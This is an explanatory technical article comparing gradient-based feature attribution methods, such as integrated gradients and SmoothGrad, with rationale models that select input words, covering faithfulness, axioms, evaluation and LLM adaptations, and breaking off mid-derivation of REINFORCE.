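# Gradient-Based Feature Attribution and Structurally Constrained Rationales: What Each Can and Cannot Guarantee

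## Feature scores, rationales and what a guarantee is

Feature attribution and rationale extraction are two ways to explain why a machine-learning model made a particular prediction. Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance. Rationale extraction requires building the model so that it first selects part of the input and then predicts from that part alone. Researchers have applied both to images and text, but text is easier to discuss on a page.

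Suppose a text classifier (a model that sorts texts into classes) receives the six-word beer review "Pours gorgeous ruby red, smells faint" and has to predict whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance. It puts the probability of "yes" at 0.90. Here are two explanations of that prediction, with invented numbers:

| | Pours | gorgeous | ruby | red | smells | faint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
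| Score | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Selected? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each word is a feature, or one unit of the input. In an image the features would be pixels, and in most language models they are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The row of scores is a feature attribution. It is post-hoc because the scores were computed after the classifier had been trained on whole reviews and had processed this whole review. Computing them did not change the model.

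The row of zeros and ones is a mask, and the words it selects, "gorgeous ruby red", are the rationale. A rationale model has two parts: a selector that produces the mask, and a predictor that receives only the selected words and must predict 0.90 from them. So the table describes two different models. The rationale model's predictor never received "smells faint", while the other model had those words among its inputs when it made its prediction.

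### Where the scores and the masks come from

Scores often come from the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's output changes as each input value changes slightly. In an image, for example, the gradient measures how much the output changes when a pixel gets slightly brighter. Words can't change by small amounts, but a language model first turns each word into a list of numbers (an embedding), and those numbers can. This gives many gradient values per word. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes two simple ways to reduce them to one. The length of the gradient vector measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the word. Multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding instead estimates what the word, as it stands, contributed to the output.

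Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, explained single predictions by the gradient of the class probability. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to deep image classifiers. They produced "saliency maps", in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the class score most. Computing a map takes one backward pass through the network (the same kind of computation that training uses) and no annotation beyond the image labels. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, attribute the popularity of post-hoc methods to their convenience, but warn that the features these methods mark as important may not be.

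Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced jointly trained rationales in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). They trained a selector and a predictor together, without any examples of correct rationales. For a review that gave a beer five stars for its look, the intended rationale was a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

That phrase is short and its words are adjacent. These two properties are called sparsity (selecting few features) and contiguity (selecting neighbouring features, so that the rationale forms phrases). Both can be measured by counting on the mask. If $z_t$ is the mask's entry at word $t$, the number of selected words is $\sum_t z_t$, and the number of transitions (places where the mask switches between 0 and 1) is $\sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$.

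The mask (0,1,1,1,0,0) selects three words and has two transitions, one before "gorgeous" and one after "red". The mask (1,0,1,0,1,0) also selects three words, "Pours", "ruby" and "smells", but it has five transitions because every neighbouring pair differs. The two masks are equally sparse, so only the transition count distinguishes the continuous phrase from the scattered words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) caps both the number of selected words and the number of transitions. A cap of three words and two transitions would allow only the first mask.

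### Why short and connected

Part of the reason is that people explain things to each other selectively. *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper urging AI researchers to read more social science, points out that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. The explainer picks one or two causes, and the listener fills in the rest. Lei and colleagues didn't test whether this holds for their rationales. They assumed that a short selection is interpretable and worked on making it predict well.

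Contiguity has more direct support. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) extracted rationales from 100 movie reviews by several methods and had three annotators rate the readability of each rationale from 1 to 5. Random words scattered through the review scored 2.07, a randomly chosen run of consecutive words scored 3.80, and passages that people had marked as evidence scored 3.82. Connected text is therefore much easier to read, but because a random passage can be almost as readable as one people chose as evidence, a high readability rating doesn't show that the model relied on those words.

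The case for short rationales is weaker. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed people rationales covering 10% of a movie review and asked them to guess the sentiment. Their guesses matched the model's label 61% of the time, compared with 63% when they saw randomly chosen words of the same total length. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied causal explanations from artificial agents. They found that satisfaction depended on whether the causes cohered, and argue that "simple or complex?" is the wrong question without a context. Shortness is probably best understood as a design preference with a plausible motive.

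### Four words for a good explanation

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping these properties separate, since an explanation can have one without the other.

One of their cases is a model with an added component that writes a textual explanation for each decision and was trained on explanations people wrote. This training tends to make its output sound right, but nothing ties the text to how the model reached its decision. They then imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none.

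*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives an example of the opposite case. A reviewer describes a beer as cloudy and gross, "like swamp water", with no head and no lacing. One of the paper's rationale models selected ". looks", "no" and "no". Its predictor received only these fragments, so they are what it used, but hardly anyone would accept them as the reason for a bad rating.

Whether faithfulness or plausibility matters more depends on who is using the explanation. For Bastings and Filippova, that is a developer trying to understand and fix a model, who needs faithfulness but not plausibility, since the model may not work the way people expect. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and want to exclude human judgement from faithfulness tests, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning wouldn't need the explanation.

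Two more terms describe the selected words themselves. A rationale is sufficient if it alone yields nearly the same prediction as the whole input, and comprehensive if little that is useful for the prediction remains outside it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales, made both into numbers. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the rationale:

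$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input with the rationale deleted. (The naming is a little awkward: a good rationale has a low sufficiency number and a high comprehensiveness number.)

Suppose a longer review praises the beer's color in its first and last sentences, and the model gives it 0.90. The first sentence alone gets 0.88, only 0.02 less, so it is sufficient. Deleting it lowers the probability by only 0.05, to 0.85, because the last sentence also praises the color, so the first sentence is far from comprehensive. Conversely, deleting "not" from "not pretty" may flip the prediction, although "not" by itself is weak evidence of anything. Redundancy was also a problem in the human annotations that DeYoung and colleagues used. Annotators had often marked enough evidence to justify a label but not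 all of it, so the team had to collect fuller annotations for several datasets.

### Guaranteed, encouraged, measured

Claims about explanations rest on different kinds of support. A property is guaranteed if it follows from a method's definition or the model's architecture, encouraged if training pushes towards it, and measured if someone has checked it on particular models and data.

Some attribution methods guarantee completeness, which means that their scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for a baseline. The baseline is a reference input standing for "no information", such as a row of blank tokens. The scores in the beer table sum to 0.40, so they would be complete if the classifier gave the blank baseline 0.50. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along the path from the baseline to the input, provably has this property, so no experiment is needed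 to check whether it will hold for the next input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call such a claim "a theorem about the method", as opposed to a hypothesis about some dataset.

A model's architecture can also provide a guarantee. Dai and Goebel's rationale model replaces every unselected feature with zeros before the predictor receives the input, which guarantees that the predictor can use only the selected features. *SPECTRA* (2021), another rationale model, places a hard limit on the rationale's length, set as a percentage of the document.

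A guarantee covers only what it states. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the words. Giving the entire 0.40 to "smells" and zero to everything else would also satisfy completeness, though it would be absurd. The architectural guarantee establishes which words reached the predictor. Jain and colleagues call their own rationales faithful "by construction", but acknowledge that this can't explain why the model selected those words or how the predictor used them. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as reflecting the model's reasoning process, which requires much more than listing the words the model had available. A fair amount of the disagreement in this field is between people who use "faithful" in these two different senses.

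Encouraged properties come from the training objective. Lei and colleagues added a penalty of $\lambda_1$ per selected word and $\lambda_2$ per transition, and set $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$ in their beer experiments. On the six-word masks, the penalty is $(3 + 2 \times 2)\lambda_1 = 7\lambda_1$ for "gorgeous ruby red" and $(3 + 2 \times 5)\lambda_1 = 13\lambda_1$ for "Pours", "ruby", "smells". Training weighs this penalty against prediction error, so it favors the scattered mask if its words reduce the error enough.

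Merely encouraging a property can fail outright. When Jain and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' model and a later variant by Bastings, Aziz and Titov, both tended to select all of the text or none of it, and Jain and colleagues had to impose a rationale length to make the comparison work. The same model often guarantees one property and only encourages another. *SPECTRA* guarantees its size limit but only encourages contiguity, and Dai and Goebel's model guarantees that unselected words stay out but only encourages the target length.

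How well gradient scores pick out words that matter is a measured property. DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by gradient, deleted the top-ranked ones in steps from 1% to 50% of the text, and averaged the drop in the predicted probability. On movie reviews the drop was 0.142, against 0.058 for a random ranking. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it was 0.059 against 0.034. Gradients beat the random ranking on both datasets, but by very different margins. No one could have predicted either figure from the definition of a gradient, so a new model on a new dataset needs a new measurement.

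DeYoung and colleagues did not apply these deletion tests to the rationale models in their benchmark. They regarded those models as "inherently faithful" because the words the predictor received were known, and they reported only how well the rationales agreed with human ones. Jacovi and Goldberg object to this kind of exemption. They argue that claims of inherent interpretability should be verified with the same tests as any post-hoc method, and they cite attention weights (a network's internal weights on different words), which were considered inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on this. Both positions are defensible if the narrow sense of "faithful" is kept separate from the broad one. Testing whether the predictor used unselected words would be pointless because it never received them, but why those words were left out and others selected remains an open question.

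Researchers have not agreed on a test for faithfulness in the broad sense. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly and rely on proxies whose results vary across tasks and models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes defining faithfulness more precisely with two conditions. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input, and the alterations must be of a kind included in the model's training. Developers can train for both conditions, which is a third approach besides computing feature scores for a finished model and building in a selector.

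## The case for explaining a trained model with gradients

Of the three approaches, computing scores for a finished model requires the least work. Suppose a hospital already uses a network that grades eye disease from photographs, and a doctor wants to know why it gave one patient a severe grade. A gradient score explains that grade, whereas training a more explainable network would produce explanations of the new network's grades.

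Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) made the most influential version of this case in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They looked for an experiment that would identify good feature scores, but none they could think of could separate three possible faults: a bad scoring method, a badly behaved model, and altered inputs unlike the training data. So they listed properties that any reasonable score should have and looked for a method that provably had them. The result was integrated gradients, which improves on simpler scores.

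### Sensitivity and contribution

Let $f(x)$ be the output that needs explaining, such as the score for one class, and let $x_i$ be one input value. The plain gradient score is

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

and it measures the output's sensitivity to $x_i$. Gradient times input is

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

and it estimates the contribution of $x_i$ to the output. (For a word, $x_i$ is a whole embedding, so the product becomes a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.)

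Sensitivity and contribution can rank features in opposite orders. For the linear model $f = 5x_1 + 0.1x_2$ at $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 100$, the gradients are 5 and 0.1, so the output is fifty times as sensitive to $x_1$. The contributions are $5x_1 = 0.5$ and $0.1x_2 = 10$, so $x_2$ supplies nearly all of the output of 10.5. Bastings and Filippova recommend keeping the terms apart because a model can be sensitive at some position in a sentence even if the word there contributed little to the output.

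Gradients of real networks are also noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed an image so slightly that people couldn't see any difference, and the gradient for a single pixel swung sharply along the way, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly. Their remedy is to average the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise $\varepsilon_k$ added:

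$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. The average still measures sensitivity, but over a small neighbourhood instead of at a point.

The evidence for SmoothGrad is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and judged its maps more coherent than those of plain gradients or integrated gradients, but they had no correct explanations to compare the maps with. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a raw map might really be central to the network's decision. If so, smoothing makes the explanation worse even though the map looks better.

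### Averaging along a path

Both simple scores use the gradient only at the input itself, so they can understate a feature that has already had its full effect. When a classifier's confidence is very high, small changes to the input may barely affect its output, leaving all of its gradients close to zero. Researchers call this saturation.

Integrated gradients deals with it by starting from a baseline $x'$ and following the straight line from there to the actual input:

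$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the network's input moves from the baseline to $x$. The integral is the average gradient along the way, and the factor in front is how far feature $i$ moves. Like gradient times input, their product estimates the feature's contribution.

Consider $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (2, 3), where the output is 6. The gradient for $x_1$ is $x_2 = 3$ and the gradient for $x_2$ is $x_1 = 2$, so gradient times input gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$, for a total of 12. Integrated gradients averages each gradient along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input, which consists of the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$ for $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The gradient for $x_1$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, so its score is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The gradient for $x_2$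 is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, so its score is $3 \times 1 = 3$. These scores add up to 6, the same as the output.

The pair (6, 6) correctly gives how much the output would fall if either feature alone were set to zero, since that would make the product zero. But the two numbers can't be shares of the output, because they add up to 12, which is twice the output.

The second example, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is the function $f = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises with slope 1 from the baseline $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so both simple scores are 0, even though the output has risen from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients averages the slope between the baseline and the input, which is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average, 0.5, by the change in input, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the change in output.

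| | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) | 3 and 2 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| $1-\max(0,1-x)$ at 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Completeness and the other axioms

It is no accident that the last two columns agree. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))$ be the output at each point of the line, so that $g(0) = f(x')$ and $g(1) = f(x)$. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

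$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus states that the total change in $g$ is the integral of its rate of change. Integrating the sum term by term therefore gives

$$f(x) - f(x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

which is completeness.

The derivation requires the gradient to exist along almost all of the line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an example where it doesn't, $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Every point on the line has $x_1 = x_2$, where the maximum has a kink, so the scores are undefined. An exact tie along the whole line should be rare for real inputs.

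A computer also has to replace the integral with a sum over $m$ points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, and advise checking the total and raising $m$ if it is off. With their formula and 20 points, the product example gives 3.15 for each feature, so the total is 6.3 instead of 6. Completeness is useful in practice because anyone can run this numerical check on each explanation.

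Their other axioms are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this in the second example.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same scores, however differently their developers built them.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
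- Linearity: if one network's output is a weighted sum of two others' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal scores.

Implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same scores, was the strongest argument against rival methods. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass a score backwards through the network, layer by layer, using special rules. They handle saturation, but Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function and get different scores from both methods. Integrated gradients always gives such networks the same scores because it depends only on the function's gradients.

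"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" goes further and claims that these requirements lead to essentially one method. The completeness proof works for any path from the baseline to the input, so each path defines its own scoring method. The paper cites a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a shared project to argue that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. It also proves that the straight path is the only one that preserves symmetry.

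Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the economic theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. The theorem covers only paths on which no feature reverses direction, and it assumes that higher demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody's share of the cost is negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so an attribution method has to allow negative scores, and allowing them admits methods that the theorem excludes.

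The product example shows how strange those methods can be. Take a path that goes once around the rectangle, from (0, 0) to (2, 0), (2, 3), (0, 3) and back to (0, 0), and then through (2, 0) to (2, 3). The resulting method satisfies all four axioms and gives $x_1$ a score of −6 and $x_2$ a score of 12. These add up to 6, as completeness requires, but the negative score for $x_1$ makes no sense because raising $x_1$ never lowers the output within the rectangle.

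Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom that rules out negative scores whenever moving features from the baseline towards their actual values can't lower the output. The methods that remain are all the averages over paths along which no feature reverses direction, which is still a large family. It includes the Shapley value, a score from game theory that switches features from their baseline to their actual values one at a time and averages over all possible orders. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the entire output of 1 to $x_1$, while the Shapley value gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves called a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

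The symmetry axiom turned out not to single out the straight path, even among single paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients. One set includes symmetry and the requirement that scores stay the same when units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

So integrated gradients still satisfies completeness and every other axiom on the list, but the argument that anyone who accepts the original axioms has to use it no longer holds. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that choosing an attribution method means choosing which axioms to keep, a trade-off that later impossibility theorems make explicit. They also point out that the user chooses the baseline and the path, and they want researchers to report both with the scores.

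The baseline is the harder of the two to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that carries no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image or zeros in place of every word embedding. But a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, since $x_i - x'_i = 0$. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this is a problem if the network is recognizing a blackbird. The drawback of zero embeddings is that no real sentence consists of them. The justification for using them is that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the natural limit.

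### What comes from leaving the model alone

The practical advantages all come from treating the model as fixed. The method doesn't retrain the model, so the model's predictions, and therefore its accuracy, don't change. It applies to any differentiable model and to any number the model computes. Sundararajan and colleagues used it on two image networks, two text networks and a chemistry network. For one of the text networks, a translation system, they explained each output token separately and found, for example, that the German "und" depended mostly on the English "and".

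The scores also give more detail than a mask of zeros and ones because they have signs and sizes. In the eye disease network, the scores were positive around the edges of lesions and negative inside them, which suggested that the network focused on the boundary. A mask could have marked the lesion but not shown this difference. Scores can be read as percentages of a prediction only because of completeness. For one molecule in the chemistry network, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%.

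The most persuasive examples are those where the scores exposed a mistake. A network that classified questions by the type of answer they required had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In the chemistry network, several atoms had identical scores even though their neighbours were different. The team examined the architecture and found that it didn't fully combine the atom features with the atom-pair features, so those atoms could only contribute identically. The team could confirm this flaw without relying on the scores. However, these are selected successes, and they don't show how often a developer would investigate a score and find no flaw.

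The one real restriction on which models gradient methods can explain is that computing a gradient requires access to the network's internals. An outside researcher can therefore use these methods on open-weight models but not on a model behind a commercial interface.

### What a score costs

For an input with $n$ words, the costs are as follows:

| Method | Computation for one prediction |
|---|---|
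| Gradient, gradient times input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | about 50 forward and 50 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients | $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes, usually with $m$ from 20 to 300 |
| Occlusion | $n + 1$ forward passes |

Occlusion, the obvious alternative, removes one word at a time and records how much the output changes. It needs one pass for the original text and one for each word, so a 20-word sentence takes 21 passes, which is less computation than integrated gradients with 50 steps. But a 1,000-word document takes 1,001 passes, and a 100 × 100 image occluded one pixel at a time takes 10,001. With a gradient method, more features make each pass larger but don't add passes. Integrated gradients can also require a lot of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 steps for the translation system because it was so nonlinear.

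Some newer methods need far more computation. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) scores each prompt token without gradients, by comparing the probability of the model's response given the full prompt with its probability when that token is unknown. Since the unknown token could be anything, the calculation runs through the model's entire vocabulary for every position in the prompt, but the user doesn't have to choose a baseline or step count. On seven prompts and six small models, the method usually beat or came close to gradient times input and other standard methods, though Shilpika and colleagues acknowledge that it takes more GPU hours.

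### Who wants to know, and what

Gradient scores are convenient and take little compute, and Bastings and Filippova argue that these scores also provide the information researchers usually want. Their 2020 paper responds to a long debate about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They note that much of that literature doesn't state what the explanation is for or who will use it. The implied goal is usually to find out which input words mattered most for a prediction, and the implied user is a model developer. For that goal and user, they see no argument for using attention, since gradient and occlusion methods are meant for exactly this purpose.

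Their technical point is that a gradient takes in the whole computation, from the word embeddings to the final output, while an attention weight shows only how strongly a network draws on one position at one stage. By that stage, the numbers at the position may already contain information from other words, so a high weight on "red" in the beer review might really reflect "gorgeous". They also find it ironic that researchers test attention weights by comparing them with gradients, which could have served as the explanation themselves. Attention does avoid a backward pass, but they consider this a minor advantage because the gradient takes one line of code and is still very fast to compute.

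This argument is strong against attention weights but much weaker against rationale models. Bastings and Filippova mention that rationale models may suit other goals better, and they accept that such models can guarantee faithful explanations. They don't endorse any particular gradient method. They also concede that a list of word scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense", because looking at input words can hardly reveal why a deep network made its prediction. For example, separate scores for the words in "not pretty" don't show that "not" reverses the meaning of "pretty". Extensions of integrated gradients can score pairs of words, but the resulting explanation is longer and harder to read.

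### Models that write text

Most of this work concerned classifiers, but language models that generate text fit the same framework. They produce one token at a time, and each step is a classification over all the tokens in the vocabulary. A developer can therefore take the chosen token's logit (its raw score before it is converted to a probability) and compute the gradient of that logit with respect to every earlier token.

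Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, adapt gradient scores to this setting with a method called Grad-ELLM. In an attention layer, each earlier token $i$ contributes a list of numbers $v_i$ with a weight $\lambda_i$, and the layer's output $o$ is the weighted sum. If $\ell_t$ is the logit of the next token, the score for token $i$ at that layer is

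$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $c$ runs over the entries of the list. This is essentially gradient times input moved inside the network: $\lambda_i v_{ic}$ is what token $i$ adds to entry $c$, and the gradient is how much the logit depends on that entry. The method then combines the scores from several layers. In practice it replaces the usual attention weights with a less concentrated version, so that a few tokens don't take all the credit.

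Huang and Chan also fix a flaw in an earlier test, which blanked out tokens at random, using the scores as probabilities. To measure sufficiency, the test kept a token with a score of 0.8 80% of the time, and scores were good if the next-token probabilities stayed close to the original. To measure comprehensiveness, it removed the same token 80% of the time, and scores were good if the probabilities changed a lot. The flaw is that a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and integrated gradients kept 18, so the random scores did better on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089.

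The corrected test raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals $\pi$, a value fixed across methods. For example, a power of 1/2 turns scores of 0.25 and 0.81 into 0.5 and 0.9, which raises their average from 0.53 to 0.7. Huang and Chan repeated the test for 19 values of $\pi$ on five datasets, using Llama (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion parameters) models.

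Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On the first model it scored 0.919, against 0.887 for DeepLIFT, 0.864 for integrated gradients and 0.779 for random scores. The gap was much smaller on the second, where Grad-ELLM scored 0.520 and random scores 0.499. Its lead on the first model comes entirely from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. Averaged over the other four datasets, it scored about 0.55 on that model, slightly below plain attention at 0.57. No method was consistently best on sufficiency. A greater concern for all these methods is that they beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5, which means using more than half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the scores put the top words in the wrong order.

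If a model reasons in several steps and uses an intermediate result in its answer, the answer's scores may fall mainly on the intermediate result, which explains little about the prompt. The usual practice is to discard the scores of generated tokens. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, instead pass those scores back to the prompt.

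Suppose a model reads a prompt with two sentences, P and Q, and writes an intermediate step before its answer. The step depends 0.9 on P and 0.1 on Q. The answer depends 0.1 on P, 0.3 on Q and 0.6 on the step. Counting only direct influence on the answer, Q seems three times as important as P. But if we pass the step's credit back to the two sentences, P gets $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.64$ and Q gets $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.36$, so P matters more. For longer texts, Walker and Ewetz put all the direct influences into a matrix $A$ and compute the total influences at once as $A(I-A)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The direct influences can come from any attribution method, including integrated gradients.

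The experiments covered four Llama and Qwen models with five underlying methods. One test used arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences inserted between the relevant ones, and measured coverage, the share of relevant sentences that received roughly an even part of the credit. The graph improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. Integrated gradients gained much less. Its coverage rose from 0.551 to 0.635 on one model and from 0.382 to 0.414 on another, and fell slightly on the other two.

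A second test deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and tracked how quickly the original output became unlikely. Using the graph gave better results in all 80 comparisons in the main results, but integrated gradients was not the best method to build it from. On MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions, integrated gradients with the graph scored 0.412 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model (lower is better), while replacing sentences and measuring the effect scored 0.341 even without the graph. The test somewhat favors the replacement method, which computes its scores with the same operation that the test uses to judge them. On the arithmetic problems, where the test was coverage, integrated gradients without the graph did better than replacement on three of the four models.

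Both adaptations lose some of the advantages of gradient scores. Grad-ELLM and the attribution graph set negative values to zero, so neither can show that a word counted against the output. They also lose completeness. The graph's scores for one output token add up to 1 because Walker and Ewetz normalize them, and this total does not measure the change in the model's output. They argue that keeping negative values would make the totals unstable as they pass through many steps. Other recent methods also trace credit through generated text. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), *FlashTrace* does so for a limited number of steps.

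Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, doubt that first-order gradients are enough for these models. They add second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes, along with attention flow and the effect of masking each token. To compare methods, they built 2,000 examples, each joining an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer to a question, and measured whether the credit went to the passage. Integrated gradients scored below zero on all four models, meaning that more credit went to the story, while HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10. The sizes are hard to interpret, because the stated formula shouldn't allow HETA's nonnegative scores to exceed 1, but the ranking still counts against integrated gradients. It is less clear that second derivatives solve the problem. For $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ at $x = 2$, both the first and second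 derivatives are zero, so of HETA's two measures of a token's effect, only masking would detect that the feature mattered.

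## The case for building the explanation's form into the model

Gradient scores estimate which words mattered to a model that received all of them. Lei and colleagues avoid part of this estimation by changing the model. It must first select a few words and then predict from those alone, so selecting the explanation is a step in producing the prediction.

They had fields such as medicine in mind, where someone has to verify the basis for a decision before acting on it. That person can read a short phrase in seconds, but would have to work out which words matter if given a score for every word. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) gives the example of someone who must classify a large collection of documents and check that the results make sense. Reading every document would take far too long, but reading a rationale for each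 might not.

Building the form into the model also gives developers control over it. Lei and colleagues keep selection separate from prediction in order to "expose knobs to directly control types of rationales that are acceptable". A developer can decide before training that rationales should be short and connected, and the model is then trained to select words that predict well in that form. Designs vary a lot in how strictly they enforce the form.

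### A selector and a predictor

The selector in Lei and colleagues' model is a neural network that gives each word a probability of being selected. The model samples a mask from those probabilities, and the predictor turns the selected words into a rating between 0 and 1. The simpler of two versions samples each word independently. In the other, each word's probability also depends on the words already selected, which makes it easier to select whole phrases.

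During training, each mask $z$ for a text $x$ has a cost:

$$\text{cost}(z) = \big(f(z,x) - y\big)^2 + \lambda_1\sum_t z_t + \lambda_2\sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $f(z,x)$ is the predictor's rating from the selected words and $y$ is the reviewer's rating. The first term is the prediction error, and the other two are the penalties on selected words and transitions.

To see how the terms trade off, suppose $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, which is in the middle of the range used for beer reviews, and $\lambda_2 = 0.0006$. If the true rating is 0.90 and the predictor outputs 0.85 from "gorgeous ruby red", the squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.0021, for a total of 0.0046. If the predictor instead output 0.88 from "Pours", "ruby" and "smells", the error would be 0.0004 and the penalty 0.0039, for a total of 0.0043. Training would then favor the scattered words, even though their penalty is almost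 twice as large.

### Why training has to sample masks

Training the predictor is routine: draw a mask, compute the error and follow its gradient. The selector is harder to train because a mask entry is either 0 or 1 and can't change slightly, so no gradient passes from the error back through the mask. The probabilities can change slightly, however, and the average cost over all possible masks changes smoothly with them. If $\theta$ stands for the selector's parameters, this average is

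$$C(\theta) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\,\text{cost}(z)$$

The sum has one term for each of the $2^n$ masks of an $n$-word text. The beer reviews average 145 words, which gives about $4 \times 10^{43}$ masks, so computing the sum directly is infeasible.

The solution, known as REINFORCE, is to rewrite the gradient of the sum as an average that sampling can estimate. Once a mask is given, its cost doesn't depend on $\theta$, so only the probability needs differentiating:

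$$\nabla_\theta C = \sum_z \text{cost}(z)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(z \mid x)$$

Because the derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$, we can replace $\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta$ with $p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$:

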